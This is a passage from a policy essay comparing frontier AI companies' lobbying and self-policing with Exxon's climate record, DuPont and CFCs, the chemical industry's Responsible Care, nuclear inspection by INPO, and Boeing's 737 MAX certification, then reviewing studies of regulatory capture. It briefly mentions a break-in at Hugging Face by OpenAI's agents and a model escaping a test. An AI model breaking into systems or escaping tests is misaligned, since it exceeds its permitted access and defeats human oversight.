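warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

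Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. If temperature rose by 1°C in a model as forcing rose by half that amount, 1.85, the model would imply 2°C of warming per doubling. A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the measurements included zero.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the test of warming per decade, and 12 passed the test that adjusted for forcing. Some projections were high and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. Their headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these four pass rates. The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

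These pass rates may slightly overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because a forecast with a wide margin of error is more likely to be consistent with the measurements. Two of the 12 datasets failed the test of warming per decade, and both lacked error bars. The researchers also calculated skill scores, which depend on the size of a forecast's errors. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than predicting no warming scores zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72% on one measure and 75% on the other, while the academic and government models averaged 69% on both. Exxon's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

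Exxon's executives said something different in public. A 1988 internal memo had proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's scientists had projected a difference of about 1.3°C in 1982.

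The company's lobbying matched its public statements. In 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, Raymond gave a speech in China questioning the need for cuts, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*. In 1998, the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil trade association, circulated a plan called *Global Climate Science Communications*, under which "victory" would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon was one of the plan's architects.

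Exxon rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that the company's understanding of climate change had developed along with everybody else's, and that its research had produced more than 150 papers (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*). He said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Exxon has also accused Oreskes of a conflict of interest because she consulted for a law firm that is suing oil companies. The law firm says it paid her for three and a half hours of work in 2017. Her consulting was worth disclosing, but it gives little reason to doubt calculations that anyone can repeat from public documents.

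Spitler is right that Exxon did not hide its climate science the way cigarette companies hid their nicotine research. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed publications. A forecast that turned out well can also seem more certain in hindsight than it was. But Exxon's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not occur, and their margins of error excluded that possibility. Spitler's reply explains how the research developed, but not why two chief executives contradicted it for years after most climate scientists had stopped doubting the human role. Ed Garvey, who worked on Exxon's climate research in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the company never tried to steer his team's work. In his view, the scientists did good science but the board didn't listen.

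Exxon cast doubt on climate science in both its lobbying and its public statements, so comparing only those two would make Exxon look consistent. We also have to compare them with what its researchers had found. For an AI company, that means comparing its lobbying with its internal tests as well as with its chief executive's essays.

AI companies can also let a trade association deny the danger for them, as oil companies did. Google belongs to NetChoice, which dismissed the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. Google's case is much milder than Exxon's, because Exxon, by Supran's account, helped plan its association's campaign. But a company that warns of a danger while paying an association to dismiss it should have to explain which position it holds.

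The AI companies resemble today's Exxon more than the Exxon of the 1990s. Exxon's executives now accept that the planet is warming, and the company has a plan to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations. The plan excludes emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn, which make up the vast majority of the total. InfluenceMap, a firm that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, concluded that Exxon's lobbying still opposes the goals of the Paris Agreement. A company can therefore stop disputing a danger and still resist the rules that would reduce it.

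Exxon also makes an argument very close to OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and another oil company, Suncor, in state court for the costs of climate change. Exxon said in February 2026 that "climate policy shouldn't be set through fragmented state-court actions", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune noted that federal courts have thrown out similar suits against oil companies, so Exxon has an obvious reason to prefer federal courts.

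The argument still has some merit, because emissions cross state borders. At the Supreme Court hearing on 5 October, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that four of the Court's earlier decisions had made interstate pollution a federal matter (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies should have been blocked too. The oil companies' lawyer replied that those cases involved more traditional claims of deception and more direct injuries (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*). Kagan pointed out that Boulder also accuses the oil companies of deception.

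A company's stated preference for federal law is easier to believe when the company also asks for strict federal requirements. OpenAI's position in 2026 is more credible by that standard than Exxon's in the Boulder case.

The comparison with Exxon is weakest on how much the public depended on the company for information. Supran and his colleagues concluded that Exxon knew as much about global warming as academic and government scientists did. Governments could therefore learn about the danger without Exxon. AI developers know more about their newest models than anyone else does, so concealment by them would do more harm.

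### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont eventually supported strict limits on one of its products. In the mid-1970s it had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light.

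At first DuPont reacted much as the cigarette companies had. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont and other chemical companies funded academic research while DuPont asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But it promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

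Consumers began avoiding CFC sprays before regulators acted. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, and US agencies then banned most sprays containing CFCs. European governments rejected this approach, so European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market.

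The table sets DuPont's later positions beside the science and the threat of further American rules.

| | Science | Threat of US rules | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | National Academy of Sciences predicts 16% ozone loss | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes limits beyond sprays | Helps organise an industry alliance against them |
| 1982–83 | Academy lowers its estimate to 2–4% | Weak under President Reagan | Has stopped funding research on substitutes |
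| 1986 | Ozone hole over Antarctica, cause disputed | EPA officials say only an 85% cut would stop chlorine building up | Supports a worldwide limit on production |
| March 1988 | Expert panel confirms losses over the northern hemisphere | Faster phase-out expected | Promises to end production |

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. It later told Congress that it decided to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals in 1988 because of the scientific consensus and its own evaluation of that consensus. The timing supports this. Early that March, its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still saying that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. An expert panel then reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Less than a week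 later, DuPont announced that it would phase out a product with sales of $600 million a year.

New science explains 1986 less completely, because researchers still disagreed then about whether industrial chlorine had caused the ozone hole. But it did play a part. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further.

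Others suspected that DuPont wanted to sell substitutes. It had identified several by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay for them unless governments limited CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, which had become only marginally profitable. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, one family of substitutes. At five times the price, 40% of the old volume would bring in twice the old revenue, although HCFCs also cost more to make.

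This motive was real, but it can't explain the timing by itself. DuPont already knew about the substitutes in 1980, when it fought the EPA's proposal. European producers feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough by 1986, yet in 1988 company officials said alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

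Fear of American rules explains the timing of the 1986 decision better. Steed and the director of the industry alliance thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already seen what happened when the United States alone restricted CFCs. A treaty would also bind its European competitors and probably give DuPont more time. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Even in 1987, the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace.

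The evidence favours a combination of these explanations. The ozone hole made American rules likely, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a treaty an attractive alternative to them. Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1988 decision only sped up a change that DuPont had begun in 1986. The new findings probably determined how quickly it acted. But the scientific evidence and the political threat grew together, so we can't say exactly how much each contributed. Maxwell and Briscoe also relied partly on DuPont officials, who told them, for example, that expiring patents had no influence on the decision.

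### What happened under the treaty

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987 with DuPont's support, required only a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Falkner (2005) calls this a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that later revisions, in which business played a key role, made the treaty effective. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The following year DuPont, which by then had substitutes to sell, urged the EPA to move faster. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) notes that scientists have since documented that the ozone layer is healing.

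DuPont supported regulating CFCs but not its new HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though much less. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical about other technologies. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and also taxed some of the extra profit that producers stood to make from scarcer CFCs.

### Whether an AI company could do the same

DuPont's example is good evidence that a company's self-interest doesn't discredit every rule it supports. Like Yandle's bootleggers, DuPont supported a rule it expected to profit from, and the Montreal Protocol still worked. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and such companies coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and recommend finding companies that would gain from a regulation and recruiting them to support it.

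Their account also suggests when to expect this support. DuPont backed a treaty when it feared stricter rules, expected the treaty to bind its competitors, and saw a way to make money afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the same incentives. State laws give them a reason to want a federal law, and both say they want rules that apply to their rivals.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could sell substitutes to customers who still needed to cool their refrigerators after the ban. Frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have no substitute to sell. A long halt to its development would leave them selling ageing models. An AI company might well support compulsory safety tests, because a careful developer could win customers from less careful competitors, but DuPont's example gives much less reason to expect it to support a halt.

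DuPont's 1975 promise also resembles AI companies' conditional promises. DuPont said it would stop if credible research showed a significant threat, but it decided for itself what counted as credible, and 13 years passed before it announced a phase-out. Anthropic's offer to slow down if the rest of the industry does has a similar weakness. Such a promise would be worth more if the company said in advance what evidence would trigger it and let someone else judge that evidence.

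Independent judgement was easier to get on ozone depletion than it is on AI risk. Scientists measured ozone loss with instruments on aircraft and on the ground, and McFarland was the only industry member of the panel whose report preceded DuPont's 1988 announcement. No comparable instrument measures the risk that an AI system escapes human control, and most of the relevant tests take place inside the AI companies.

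Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, so uncertainty about AI is not enough reason to postpone rules. But the hole was visible and frightening, and it developed gradually enough to leave time for a treaty. The break-in at Hugging Face has alarmed legislators in a similar way, though it did far less damage, and a catastrophe may come without an equally clear warning.

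## Chemical plants, nuclear power and airliners

AI companies carry out most of the safety tests on their own models while also lobbying. Defenders can point out that many regulated industries lobby and help to police themselves. Three American industries took self-policing especially far. Chemical makers wrote their own safety code, the owners of nuclear plants set up their own inspectorate, and the government let Boeing employees approve much of the work on the company's aircraft. The results ranged from very good to disastrous, so the fact that self-policing is common does not show that it is safe.

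### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

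The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices, which covered procedures and staff but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

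The association originally existed to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it kept that aim. Nick Basta, a trade journalist who admires the later programme, notes that some people think the programme began as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation". Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public or the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. The association may have been sincere about its codes, but it stood to gain from them even if they improved only the industry's image.

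*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. It used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. For each type of product and each year, they therefore estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and compared that with what it did emit:

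relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

They averaged the results for each company's plants, giving more weight to larger plants, and measured how much the average fell each year.

The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same lines of business, and they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, although that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately at the start, which would have made them look dirtier relative to non-members than they were. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than non-members.

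The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. But only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention towards companies outside it. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

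King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Membership made a dirty company look like the careful ones, so it had good reason to join, and it could then do as little as it liked. King and Lenox also point out that chemical companies shared a reputation. Fishermen who take too many fish run out of them, but chemical companies could protect their reputation with publicity as well as by polluting less.

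Later research is divided. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 chemical plants and corrects for differences between companies that join and companies that don't. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, but also cite studies that found other programmes quite effective. None of this research settles whether Responsible Care prevented accidents like Bhopal. King and Lenox did not try to measure that, because serious accidents are too rare to be much use in judging a single company.

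The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has since added outside checks. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. We can't tell how much the programme contributed without figures for non-members. But outside checks were the obvious remedy for the weakness that King and Lenox found. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits their research with helping to improve the programme.

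### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

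INPO continuously collects data from its members, such as how well components perform and how often something goes wrong. A utility can use the data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. INPO also visits the plants with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. If a team finds a serious enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other utilities do.

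Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Utilities could leave INPO, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes their willingness to accept this scrutiny to the personal involvement of chief executives and harsh but private reviews by peers. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face competitors and colleagues who know about it.

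Insurance gives them a stronger reason. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, but under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls these payments retrospective premiums. Devanney, a blogger who scorns the NRC and admires INPO, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho reports only that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

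INPO can also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Federal authority does seem to be what makes INPO work, although Claims Journal says it isn't. Executives may rarely mention the NRC at their meetings, but they know that a plant that ignores INPO may be reported to the NRC, which can close it.

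American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. The country has not had another nuclear accident on that scale. INPO was only partly responsible for this record, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Safety was also profitable. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

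The nuclear industry has still lobbied for lighter regulation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Nuclear industry push for reduced oversight gaining traction* reported that almost everyone at the meetings on proposed cuts to oversight was either NRC staff or an industry representative. In 2026 Nieh defended a plan to reduce inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was extremely robust. He may be right about today's plants, but if INPO works partly because the NRC backs it, INPO's success is a poor reason to weaken the NRC.

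INPO also depends on every company joining, and new companies have been slow to do so. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo, a startup backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join that year. An adviser to another startup, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing what the NRC would require. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, and some will probably join later. But an accident at a plant outside INPO could turn the public against the whole industry.

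### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American-made airliner as safe. For more than 50 years it has relied on the manufacturers' own employees to do some of the work. Under the present system, which began in 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside the manufacturer to act on its behalf. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Congress gave Boeing its power* (2019), Boeing paid the employees in its unit and said there were 1,000 of them.

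The FAA first decides which tasks to delegate. The company's authorised representatives then check the design against the FAA's rules. The FAA reviews their work, focusing on the greatest risks, before it issues a certificate. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

The FAA had sensible reasons to delegate. It was short of staff and slow, a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best, and other countries' regulators delegate too. American aviation was also extremely safe while delegation grew. The risk of a fatal airline accident in the United States had fallen by 95% since 1997, and only one passenger had died in more than 90 million flights over a decade, according to a briefing paper by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). By 2015, one manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design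 decisions for its own aircraft, according to a government inspector quoted in POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the software relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

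The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how delegation contributed. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

The committee found that Boeing's representatives knew about four matters that they apparently did not report to the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan by Boeing staff to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Four representatives knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2016 a representative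 asked others at Boeing whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if its sensor data were wrong. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor alert that did not work.

Some of this silence broke no FAA rules, because the representatives often had no duty to pass on such information. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

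FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. In a 2015 settlement, the agency required the two heads of Boeing's unit to stop advocating for the company. Boeing later failed to meet some of its obligations, but the FAA did not use its power to seek up to $24 million in further penalties, according to a Washington Post article that the committee cites.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence consists of Boeing's own emails, test results and survey, which are hard to dismiss as partisan. The report shows that the FAA lacked information that would have made the danger much easier to see, though it can't show that the FAA would have prevented the crashes if it had done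 more of the work itself.

### The 2018 law and the reforms after the crashes

Boeing lobbied for more delegation as airlines began flying the MAX. In October 2018, the month of the first crash, President Trump signed a law renewing the FAA's powers. A few paragraphs in the 463-page law made it harder for the FAA to take back work it had delegated, and let manufacturers challenge FAA officials in safety disputes. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) calls this one of Boeing's biggest lobbying wins. Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) quotes Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer, as saying that the law "mandated regulatory capture".

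International Business Times reported that Boeing argued the FAA's slowness made it harder to compete with Airbus, and that the company helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law. AI companies make much the same argument about competing with China. The argument has some force, since a slow regulator can make a company lose sales, but it doesn't show which checks are safe to remove.

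AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019) points out that the FAA had certified the MAX under the older rules, so the law did not cause the crashes. The law is better evidence about Boeing's lobbying. Boeing's survey had already found that many of its representatives felt pressured, but the company still sought a law that would make the FAA depend on them more.

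In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems critical to safety, gave the agency a say over which of their employees could act on its behalf, and created penalties for interfering with those employees. The next month Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. Boeing employees continued to act for the agency, however, and in 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that the company had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against them, partly because it could still affect their pay.

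### Why nuclear inspection worked better

The table compares Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it, nuclear power today, and Boeing before the crashes.

| | Responsible Care | Nuclear power | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Each company inspects itself | INPO and the NRC | Boeing employees, with review by the FAA |
| Who pays | Each company | The utilities jointly pay for INPO | Boeing pays its own employees |
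| Who can punish | The trade association, which had expelled nobody | The NRC and insurers | The FAA, which did not always use its powers |
| Whether firms share accident costs | Only through the industry's reputation | Yes, by law and through reputation | Very little, and a rival may gain sales |

Industry paid for the checks in all three cases, so industry funding doesn't necessarily ruin a check. The representatives who checked Boeing's work depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. INPO's inspectors depend instead on the whole nuclear industry, which suffers if one plant hides a fault.

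Sharing the cost of accidents can also make companies less careful. Suppose 100 plants split the cost of any accident equally, and a precaution that costs one plant $1 million would prevent $10 million in expected damage. That plant would save only $100,000, so it would not choose to take the precaution. But the other 99 would together save $9.9 million, which gives them a strong reason to pay for inspectors who insist on it. Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when the whole industry pays for a failure, individual companies are tempted to leave the effort to others. Chemical companies had no solution to this problem, but the utilities solved it with inspectors who could find the careless plants, and with insurers and a regulator who could punish them.

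Whether lobbying alongside safety work is dangerous therefore depends on what the industry lobbies for. An aircraft maker that asks for a tax cut does not make its aircraft less safe. But Boeing lobbied to weaken the outside check on its own employees, and cuts to NRC inspections could do similar damage in nuclear power.

### What AI companies have in place

Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI companies are few in number, which helps. But AI companies compete fiercely, whereas King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between utilities. A utility could warn others about a faulty valve with little harm to itself, but an AI company that explains exactly how its model escaped a test may reveal how it trains its models.

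AI companies still do most of their own inspection. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 improve on Responsible Care in the 1990s. Unlike Boeing's representatives, the auditors won't be company employees, though each developer will choose and pay its own. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be more like INPO's if a single body employed them and could compare the companies.

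King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the program. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. State laws require developers to report some incidents, but no public record would let a researcher check whether the companies that make the most safety promises have the fewest accidents.

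The EU and some American states can fine AI developers, but no federal law requires them to get approval before releasing a model, as Boeing must before selling an airliner. The White House accord relies on goodwill, much as Responsible Care originally did.

AI companies don't have to pay for one another's accidents. They partly share a reputation, since the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to calls for rules on every frontier developer. But a shared reputation was not enough to make the chemical companies in Responsible Care clean up faster. A law like the Price-Anderson Act would give AI companies a financial reason to inspect one another, although it could cover only accidents they could afford.

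## Whether company research persuades regulators, experts and the public

Officials who write rules for AI companies depend partly on the companies' own safety tests. Regulators who accept this evidence too readily may be subject to information capture, but experts and the public may ignore a true warning if they are too quick to dismiss it. Researchers have studied what companies submit to governments and how policy experts think companies influence officials, but the most useful experiment on how readers treat evidence from a source with a stake in the outcome comes from medicine.

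### What businesses cite in public comments

Anyone can comment when an American agency consults on a rule, so researchers can compare what companies submit with what others submit. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, run by ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns, and files without usable text.

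The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every passage that cited a source through a link, footnote or reference list. In a check against 101 hand-annotated comments, about 80% of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those it should have found. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Their comparisons between types of commenter adjust for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

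In a comment of average length, a typical business cited about four sources, while a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times. Trade associations cited laws and government documents much more often than businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

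Tran and colleagues did not find that businesses cited their own work more than other commenters did. They had expected to, because an earlier study had found this pattern among food companies. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 54.8% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

In the paper's figures, businesses' own work made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the paper's discussion, which says that businesses referred to their own research most often. Businesses relied more on preprints (papers that have not been through peer review), which made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research and 39% of universities'.

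Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. They think the risk lies with a small set of organisations, from several sectors, that keep submitting their own evidence.

### What the comments can't show

Citation counts are a poor measure of AI companies' advantage over regulators. Suppose a developer tells an agency how often its unreleased model refuses to help with a cyberattack. Only the developer has run the test, so it has nothing to cite. A critic could cite ten papers and still know less about the model. The companies with the most private knowledge may therefore cite the least. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that businesses may be relying on assertion or their own authority.

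The study probably undercounted company research. AI companies publish many technical reports on their own websites, and the study would generally count these as websites, not research. It also left out reports attached to comments, so a company that attached its own study and summarised it without a formal citation would appear to have supplied no evidence. Its "business" category covers every kind of company that commented, so we can learn little from the results about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

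The study also can't show whether the comments changed anything, because many of these consultations have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects, which Tran and colleagues review, is mixed. Some studies found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. But a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. That study argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their decisions easier to defend in court.

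### Influence outside the public record

Public comments contain only what a company is willing to publish under its name. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to learn about less visible forms of influence by interviewing policy experts in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews, with current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks among the interviewees, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows in how many interviews the experts identified each channel of influence as important.

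| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold evidence or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
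| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The interviews and the comments are fairly consistent. If companies influence policy mostly by choosing what to discuss and what to withhold, we wouldn't expect citation counts to show their influence. One interviewee complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

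Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. This is some evidence against David Sacks's theory that AI companies use fear to get rules that hurt startups. However, one interviewee said large companies might want the law to require what they already do.

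Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they may have prompted some answers by showing a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs and the state laws on frontier AI. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, which may differ from how well it works.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety research to influence regulation. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid a law and trying to change the law. Encrypting personal data, for example, may help a company argue that privacy rules no longer cover the data. Safety evaluations may instead affect future laws by persuading legislators that voluntary, industry-run standards are enough.

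One example is Anthropic's 2024 argument, about California's SB 1047, that the science of evaluating models was too young for prescriptive rules. A clearer example is Google's response to the EU's draft AI Act. Google wanted developers to prioritize techniques that protect privacy, and said this would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. A technique that does protect people's data could therefore also prevent outside checks.

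Yew and Judge interpret what companies wrote and do not measure whether it persuaded anyone. They also accept that the techniques may work as claimed. The science of evaluating AI models was indeed young in 2024, so the argument could be both convenient and true. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had dropped it by June 2026, when he asked for compulsory testing.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to list every method of capture. Their taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 collected by their own experts.

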